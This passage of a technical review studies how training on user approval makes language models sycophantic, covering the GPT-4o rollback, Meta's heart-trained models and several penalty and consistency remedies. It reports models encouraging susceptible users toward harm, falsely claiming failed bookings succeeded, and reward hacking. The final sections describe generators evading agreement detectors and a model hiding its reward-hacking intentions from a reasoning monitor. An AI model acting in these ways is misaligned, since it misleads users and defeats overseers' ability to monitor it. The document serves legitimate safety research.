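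The projection increased training time by 2.4%, peak GPU memory by 4.2 gigabytes and ordinary memory by about 13 gigabytes. It also blocks good changes to the judge along with bad ones. On ordinary prompts, about 45% of what it removed would have improved the judging and 40% would have harmed it. On manipulated prompts, the shares were 15% and 76%. The probes need to resemble the training task. Safety probes raised answer quality by 10.7 points on manipulated safety prompts but by only 2.8 on general-knowledge questions.

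No experiment has compared the projection with rephrased questions or a slow teacher on the same task. Rephrasing suits problems with short answers that a program can match, while the projection needs a judge that gives explicit verdicts. Having the judge solve the problem before it sees the generator's answer can reduce its errors, but its solutions will be worse if training has damaged the model's ability to solve problems.

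Whichever repair they use, developers can check the judge against a few outside labels. Zhu and colleagues estimated how often the judge agreed with GPT-5 from random samples of the model's current answers. The true agreement rate was 91.1% in one healthy run and 74.4% in one damaged run. Estimates from only 32 labels averaged 90.5% and 73.3%, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points, so 32 labels were usually enough to distinguish the two runs.

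## When users' reactions become the reward

If a company trains a chat model on its users' thumbs-up clicks, hearts or return visits, those users become the evaluator. Developers cannot hold this evaluator fixed, as they can by freezing a judge that shares its parameters with the generator. Each new model changes what users see and react to, and may also change who keeps using the product.

The evidence is stronger for the early links of this loop than for the later ones.

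| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users react more warmly to some kinds of reply | Measured on live traffic |
| A reward model can predict their reactions | Measured on live traffic |
| Training on the predictions changes the replies and draws more reactions | Measured in a live experiment |
| Users who react warmly come back more often | Measured, but only as a correlation |
| Users who like agreement stay while others leave | Inferred |
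| Using the model makes people like its style more | Assumed in mathematical models |
| Each generation is therefore more agreeable than the last | Inferred |

The live measurements cover users' reactions, the tone of replies, engagement and return visits, but not how often a model endorsed a false belief. The conclusion that warmer models are more sycophantic is therefore also partly an inference.

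### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

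Changes to a reward that each pass testing alone can still produce sycophancy when combined. Suppose the existing rewards score correcting the user 0.35 points higher than agreeing, and each of three changes shifts that gap 0.15 points towards agreement. With any one change, correction still scores 0.2 points higher and training favours it. With all three, agreement scores 0.1 points higher, so training favours agreement. OpenAI has not published its reward weights or reward gaps, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

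OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that each change "may have played a part", and that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs signals as an existing part of how the company teaches its models. The later account presents the thumbs reward as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs signals in some other way, but neither account explains the difference. The episode is consistent with the theory that user feedback causes sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate user feedback as the cause.

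Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the model.

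By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

Former and current employees gave the *New York Times* an account similar to OpenAI's. The newspaper reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. The important difference is that OpenAI said only that users liked the model.

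### What hearts taught Meta's model

OpenAI did not publish the thumbs signal's separate effect, but Meta has published an experiment that isolates a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

The researchers collected a million replies, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict which ones did. Given one reply with a heart and one without, this reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It also predicted users' behaviour in later tests. Across ten earlier chat models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

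They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
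| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so the replies got worse by the annotators' standard while users reacted more warmly.

The most heavily optimised version sometimes said "Bye!" turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the two occur together even when the farewell didn't cause the heart. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the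 most heavily optimised version, but more than half of the rise in "bye" had already happened at the lower weight.

The extra farewells can explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. Even if a farewell doubled a reply's chance of a heart, adding farewells to 2.1% of replies would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers observed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The experiment did not measure sycophancy, but the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against warm replies that were false.

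A later Meta team found the same link between approval and farewells. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict the thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. The team concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning.

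### Why A/B tests pass faults that users like

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new model, leaves others with the old one and compares the two groups. Random assignment makes this good evidence of what the new model causes, but only for the outcomes that the developer measures. Suppose average approval $U$ depends on the quality of the help, $q$, and on sycophancy, $s$. For small changes,

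$$\Delta U = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s$$

where $a$ and $b$ are how strongly approval responds to each. If users like sycophancy, $b$ is positive. A model that loses two points of approval through worse help and gains five through flattery finishes three points ahead. Testing more users makes the three points more certain, but does not reveal the loss and gain behind them.

The test is weaker still when it measures the same reactions that training rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the April update partly on those thumbs ratings. A generator that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved.

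A/B tests do catch faults that users dislike. The twelfth version of Meta's character model was overtrained against its reward model, which scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time on prompts from users but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the week-long A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and Meta changed course. The version also overused emojis, a fault the A/B tests revealed only once engagement fell. Emoji use had already jumped in the eleventh version, but engagement per active user rose by 18.2% in that version's test.

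In a more recent release, approval and sycophancy rose together. xAI tested early builds of Grok 4.1 on live traffic for two weeks in November 2025, and users preferred them to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a separate test of sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, scores rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering. Users may have preferred the new model for good reasons, and there is no evidence that sycophancy contributed to their preference. But the live comparison alone would not have revealed the increase in sycophancy.

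Some harms also happen where no product can record them. Cheng and colleagues found that a model that agreed with participants left them less willing to repair a relationship, but a test based on ratings or return visits would have selected that model.

The remedy is to measure the suspected fault directly in both versions. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. These measures work only if someone has thought of the fault beforehand, or if the people deciding on the launch take testers' impressions seriously enough.

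### When only some users reward agreement

An average can also hide a fault that affects few people. Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce such a fault. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users.

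In one setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. When only 2% did, it learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to the rest. It could tell these users apart because the prompts described each user's character, for example as gullible or independent. It also learned to target them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

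Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after this training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Mixing safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful encouragement. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, the trained model had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

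Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, reproduced the targeting and found that it depends on whether the generator can see what a user wants. Their simulated users talk about emotional problems, and some privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Let $v$ be the share of these validation-seekers, $\Delta_v$ the reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies among them, and $\Delta_o$ the gap among other users. A generator that cannot tell the groups apart faces the average:

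$$\Delta = v\,\Delta_v + (1-v)\,\Delta_o$$

Suppose $\Delta_v$ is 1 and $\Delta_o$ is −0.1. If the generator can tell which users want validation, training favours agreement with those users, however few they are. If it cannot, training favours agreement with all users when more than about 9% of them want validation, and discourages it with all users when fewer do.

To test the hidden case, Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with validation-seekers making up between 0 and 50% of users. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster at fault in half of them. Before this training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning that its replies cleared them of being in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left that rate almost unchanged, but each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers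 raised it by three to four points.

The researchers used signal-detection theory to ask whether the model had lost its ability to recognise fault. If $H$ is the share of not-at-fault posters it endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it endorses more readily. The untrained model's rates of 61% and 34% give a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. Moving from no validation-seekers to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ slightly, by 0.12. Applied to the untrained model, those changes would raise the endorsement rates to about 79% and 50%. The model could still tell who was at fault, but it had lowered its bar for everyone.

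Endorsement rose even for at-fault posters who asked to be told directly if they were wrong, by 11 points compared with 13 for those who made no such request. This is partly because replies that challenged the user were rare in the training data, so users who might have welcomed a challenge seldom had one to reward.

When the training prompts stated the user's goal, the model endorsed at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed other posters less often than before. This matches what Williams and colleagues found. Compared with their starting models, five of six usable public models that other groups had trained for empathy also more often endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Those comparisons do not isolate the cause. The researchers had also predicted the effect for two specific models but clearly found it in only one.

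Neither study involved real users, and the designers of a simulator partly choose how strongly it rewards validation. Real chat products probably lie between the two cases. Few people say that they want validation, but their wording, their history and any memory the product keeps may reveal it.

### Who stays to react

Users' reactions can drift even if no user changes their mind, because the people who leave stop reacting. Suppose half of a product's users like agreement and half dislike it, and the model is agreeable. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stay each month, the first group makes up 67% of users after six months. If its members are also three times as likely to click as the second group's, they supply 86% of the clicks. A reward model trained on those clicks would learn a stronger preference for agreement than the original users had.

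Evidence supports only parts of this. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in a user's first-day rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but satisfied people may both click hearts and return for reasons unrelated to the model's tone. The study also did not record whether the users who left had wanted more candour.

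Some users become attached to an agreeable model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate GPT-4o. Such stories do not show how common the attachment is, or how many people quietly left because they found the model insincere. A company could measure this by randomly assigning new users to a more or less agreeable model, then comparing the preferences of users who stay with the preferences all users stated at the start.

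### Selection over many generations

Research on self-consuming models, which train on their own earlier outputs, follows the loop over many rounds. In Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, people choose among a model's outputs and their choices train the next model. When they choose from a very large number of candidates, the probability of an output $x$ changes according to

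$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{Z_t} + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here $r_t(x)$ is how well the output fits people's current tastes, $\tau$ is how sharply they choose, and $Z_t$ makes the first fraction sum to one. A share $\eta$ of the training data consists of chosen outputs, and the rest comes from fixed reference data, $p_{\text{ref}}$.

Without reference data ($\eta = 1$), each round reweights outputs by $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$, so a larger $\tau$ means stronger selection. KL-penalised training with a penalty weight of $1/\beta$ likewise reweights replies by $e^{\beta r}$. But here each round starts where the previous one ended, so the selection pressure adds up. With a gap of 0.2 and $\tau = 1$, one round raises agreement only from 30% to 34%, but ten rounds raise it to 76% and twenty to 96%. A KL penalty does not prevent this if it measures drift only from the previous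 generation.

Wei and colleagues also let people's preferences shift after each round, part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs, so people come to like what the model already produces. The researchers prove that without reference data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and people's preferences eventually displaces all the others, so which output wins depends on the starting point.

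They tested this with an image generator and simulated choices. When the initial preference was for aeroplanes, the share of images showing aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats similarly took over when the initial preference was for cats. With real photographs making up 90% of the training data, the categories stayed roughly equal whatever the initial preference. The proof requires a far larger share of real data than this. Even at $\tau = 1$, its condition holds only if reference data make up over 99.7% of the total, and the experiment used $\tau = 5$, for which the condition is much stricter. The need for some outside data is therefore better established than the amount required.

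Changing tastes play a smaller part in the experiment than in the theory. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, or at most 18% over the whole run. Repeated selection by people with nearly fixed tastes was enough to produce most of the narrowing.

Part of this resembles the training of chat models. For each new version of Meta's character model, Nie and colleagues used rejection sampling on recent users' prompts. But three differences make a complete collapse less likely:

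- Chat developers also train on human-written examples, safety data and older datasets, which act as reference data.
- A chat model answers prompts, and new prompts keep arriving from outside the loop. The image generator had no prompts to answer.
- The theory gives all users a single set of tastes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) instead allows for people who differ from one another and choose inconsistently.

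Chat models also learn from each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that do this while people select some of the training data. Earlier work had found that more selection always brings an isolated model's outputs closer to what the selectors prefer. With two models, selection for one can change the other's outputs, which return as training data and can leave the first model further from its own users' preferences. The proofs assume loss functions with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have, although the researchers report similar behaviour in experiments. The analysis defines success as giving people what they prefer, so a model that flatters users who prefer flattery would count as successful.

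In these models people select outputs directly, whereas most chat developers train a reward model in between. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what happens when developers keep retraining that reward model on the generator's outputs. If the generator has parameters $\theta$ and the next reward model has parameters $\phi(\theta)$, the full effect of a change in $\theta$ on the reward $J$ is

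$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}$$

The first term is the ordinary training gradient. The second is the generator's influence on its future evaluator, which standard training leaves out. Without the second term, the generator drifts towards low-quality replies that the reward model overrates, and the feedback on those replies reinforces the reward model's errors. Gauthier and colleagues prevented this in a one-billion-parameter Llama model by penalizing the generator's influence on its evaluator.

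The 15 versions of Meta's character model are the closest published record of such a loop in a real product, although trained annotators supplied most of the reward. The model did not collapse, but it overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". The developers then cleaned the training data and cut the repetition by 60%. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues tracked a dozen characteristics across versions, including emojis, lists and preachiness, but not how often the characters endorsed something false or harmful.

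## Correcting the preference data and the reward

Developers cannot stop people from liking agreement, but they can change how much they reward a language model for it. They can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, or add training examples in which agreeing brings no advantage. With either method, they have to distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right.

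### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

Shapira and colleagues ask how training can avoid increasing sycophancy while keeping as much as possible of what else the reward teaches. Their constraint covers prompts that convey a false belief. On each such prompt, the trained generator may not agree more often than the starting model did:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

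Many generators satisfy this, including the untrained one. The researchers choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$, the generator that ordinary training would produce. Theorem 6 proves that exactly one generator fits this description. Ordinary training reaches it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing reply, and the smallest sufficient penalty is

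$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m^1_\beta(x)}{m^0_\beta(x)}\right\}$$

As before, $m^1_\beta$ and $m^0_\beta$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting replies. A penalty of $\lambda$ divides the weight of each agreeing reply by $e^{\beta\lambda}$, so the share of agreement after training becomes

$$\frac{p_1\,m^1_\beta\,e^{-\beta\lambda}}{p_1\,m^1_\beta\,e^{-\beta\lambda} + p_0\,m^0_\beta}$$

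This equals the starting share $p_1$ when $m^1_\beta\,e^{-\beta\lambda} = m^0_\beta$, and solving for $\lambda$ gives the formula. If $m^1_\beta$ is already the smaller of the two, training reduces agreement even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero.

In the worked example, the generator starts at 30% agreement and agreeing replies score one point higher. The penalty is 1 at every $\beta$, which cancels that difference, so agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76% or 98%.

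When scores vary within each kind of reply, the penalty needed depends on the pressure $\beta$. For example, corrections might all score 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing replies score 0 and the other scores 3. No penalty is then needed at $\beta = 2$, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.47 at $\beta = 3$ and 1.08 at $\beta = 5$. A developer who chose the penalty using a lightly trained pilot would therefore set it too low for the full run.

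The penalty also leaves the ranking among agreeing replies unchanged. In that case at $\beta = 5$, it brings agreement back to 30%, but nearly all the agreeing replies are now the kind that the reward model overrates, which were one in 100 at the start. If those replies score well because they flatter the user most, the trained model agrees no more often than before but flatters the user more when it agrees.

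The constraint also forbids only increases in sycophancy, so it does not remove sycophancy that was present before preference training, such as the high rates that Yang, Zehr and colleagues found.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Suppose half the prompts have a gap of 1, the other half have no gap, and the generator starts at 30% agreement on all of them. At $\beta = 2$, the single penalty is about 0.6. Agreement then rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

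Group normalisation, which GRPO uses, makes small errors in the size of the penalty matter more. A penalty of 0.95 against a gap of 1 leaves a gap of 0.05, which at $\beta = 2$ would raise agreement only from 30% to 32%. But if only agreement affects the scores, dividing by their standard deviation gives the remaining 0.05 as much effect on the training update as the original gap.

Shapira and colleagues proved these results but did not train a model with the penalty. To use the penalty, a developer must know which prompts convey a false belief and which replies endorse it. The researchers suggest detecting agreement with an LLM judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of a model's activations. They expect all of these to make errors that training could exploit.

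### An agreement signal inside the reward model

An earlier experiment had already subtracted such a signal from a reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for sycophancy in the activations of the reward model, the internal numbers it computes while reading a reply. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell sycophantic replies from others. With about 400 examples in all, it classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. The corrected reward was

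$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ is the probe's score. They set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across replies to the same prompt.

In their test, a model commented on poems that the user said they liked, said they disliked, or gave no opinion on. GPT-4 judged whether the comments in the first two cases were more positive than those in the third. For Starling-LM, a small chat model, they were more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it. The difference between the two rates measures how much the user's stated opinion affects the model's comments.

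The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to replies from another small model, with N up to 32. Under UltraRM, a public reward model with 13 billion parameters, the difference grew as N increased, but with the penalty it shrank. Under Starling-RM, which learned only from synthetic preferences, selection alone reduced the difference, and the penalty reduced it further.

Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment as support for a single penalty, but the support is only partial. Papadatos and Freedman selected among finished replies rather than training a generator against the corrected reward, and some of the probe's training examples were comments on poems much like those in the test. Their score also has no lower limit, so a reply that looks less sycophantic than a neutral one earns a further bonus, whereas the penalty in Theorem 6 stops at zero.

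An early version of the probe, trained only on questions of opinion, wrongly gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. The researchers then added examples in which the user stated whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled a reply sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong.

### Examples that separate truth from opinion

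Developers can also leave the reward alone and add training examples that teach the model to ignore an unsupported opinion. Wei, Huang and colleagues built such examples from 17 public datasets of labelled text in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can write a true claim (the sentence is positive) and a false one (it is not). The program then adds an invented user who agrees or disagrees with the claim, and sets the correct answer by the label alone. A model that always agrees or always disagrees with the user will therefore get some of these examples wrong.

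The training claims must be ones the model can already label correctly as true or false. Otherwise it has no basis for choosing the correct answer over the user's opinion, and it may learn to guess. The researchers therefore tested each model on about 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and discarded those it got wrong. They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps on five parts new data to one part ordinary instructions. This took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

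After the training, the models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. The larger models had mostly agreed with users who endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but after the training they almost always answered correctly. The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, instead began to agree with every false sum. A 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically when the researchers did not filter out the claims it did not know.

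These results have two weaknesses. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would have scored perfectly. The improvement on opinions may also be narrow. Papadatos and Freedman describe a fall in sycophancy of about 20% on survey questions about language research, but say it did not extend to philosophy or politics. The training prompts had introduced every user as a professor of linguistics.

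Training a model only on examples in which the user is right can make it sycophantic. To produce sycophantic models for study, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. This often made the models confirm wrong answers too. A developer could accidentally produce the same effect by removing every example of a mistaken user from the training data.

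Removing agreeable replies from preference data may not be enough either. A filter for agreement would have removed little from the data that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic.

### The same answer with and without the cue

Consistency training doesn't need answers labeled as true or false. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of it at Google in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both versions start from a pair of prompts, a plain question and the same question with a cue added, such as a statement that the user likes answer A.

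In the version that works on outputs, the current model answers the plain question, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give that same reply when the cue is present. The version that works on activations instead reduces the loss

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the model before this training. The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share. Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could help by overwriting the activations of Gemma 2 2B with those from the plain question. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%.

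The table gives that share as a percentage for each model and method. In the DPO column, the model learned to prefer its reply to the plain question over its reply to the question with the cue. In the last column, it learned from replies by GPT-3.5, a much older model.

| Model | Before | Same output | Same activations | DPO | Older model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
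| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

Consistency training helped every model, though it helped Gemini the least because Gemini was the least sycophantic to begin with. Training on the output lowered Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 89.1%. Training on the older model's replies lowered it by 24 points, which is a good reason to use the model's own current answers.

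The user in the training pairs always suggested a wrong answer. A model could therefore do well in training by treating any suggestion as a sign that the answer is wrong, and it would also score well on a test with only wrong suggestions. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much.

The method can copy only what the model does without the cue, so it depends on that behaviour being good. Africa and Mani applied both versions to their deliberately sycophantic models. Matching activations raised sycophancy in 90% of runs, and by an average of 18.8 percentage points across all runs. Matching outputs raised it by 10.0 points, but results varied too much between runs to rule out chance. They attribute this to the models' answers to the plain prompts, which were often already sycophantic.

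Africa and Mani also tried five methods that use a model's own outputs as labels, such as keeping the reply in which it is most confident. These methods raised sycophancy in Llama base models by an average of 19.8 points but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. They recommend reducing sycophancy before any consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

Synthetic examples and consistency training lower the starting rate of agreement but don't remove the reward for it. If consistency training cut agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 10%, and preference training with a one-point gap at $\beta = 2$ followed, agreement would climb back to 45%, compared with 76% without the consistency training. Developers therefore have reason to fix the reward as well, or to train on the synthetic examples last.

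### What laboratories report

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began to train directly against sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the last GPT-4o model scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 model that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

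The live figures are more informative because the prompts came from users rather than from a set the developers chose. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward. OpenAI also does not say whether the scorer used in training graded the tests. If it did, a model that had learned to get high scores from it would look better on both sets of prompts. The section on sycophancy does not report how often the models contradicted users who were right.

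OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment work that ranged from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading of replies during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these were coding tasks, the result is not evidence about flattery or false beliefs.

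*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether AI agents can find such training methods themselves. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

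For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the best methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. They also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on the seven failures that the humans addressed, including sycophancy. But the humans had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150.

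For sycophancy, the agents mostly rediscovered the earlier remedy. In 98% of their methods, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on the synthetic data of Wei and colleagues. Chen and colleagues re-ran the sycophancy search with and without parts of the set-up, and the search closed between 17.1% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that much of the measured sycophancy remained.

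In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on an audit of all ten failures together, compared with 72% for the released model. The gains from the agents' methods may not survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the researchers did not test.

### When training evades the detector

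A penalty for agreement adds another evaluator, the detector, whose errors the generator can also exploit. In the worked example at $\beta = 5$ with a penalty of 1, a perfect detector would hold agreement at 30%. If the detector instead misses one agreeing reply in ten but never flags a correction, agreement is 87%, and 94% of the agreeing replies are ones it misses.

A heavier penalty barely helps, because it applies only to replies the detector catches. Even an unlimited penalty would leave agreement at 86%. At $\beta = 2$, the same detector with a penalty of 1 limits agreement to 41%, so an imperfect detector is much more useful under moderate pressure.

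Sycophantic replies can get past a detector without looking evasive. For example, a model could stop telling users that they are right but still explain how exercise keeps muscle from turning into fat, which accepts the false premise that muscle can turn into fat. A detector that had learned to recognise phrases of agreement would miss that reply.

Reading activations instead of text does not necessarily solve this. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, cite evidence that capable models can disguise their activations when trained against a monitor that reads them. They therefore use their probes only after training, to steer a model away from reward hacking as it works. Papadatos and Freedman's probe is less exposed to this problem because it reads the reward model, whose parameters the generator cannot change.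 The generator could still find wording that the probe misreads.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to reward hack. The model learned to hide its intention and kept reward hacking. The researchers therefore recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning.

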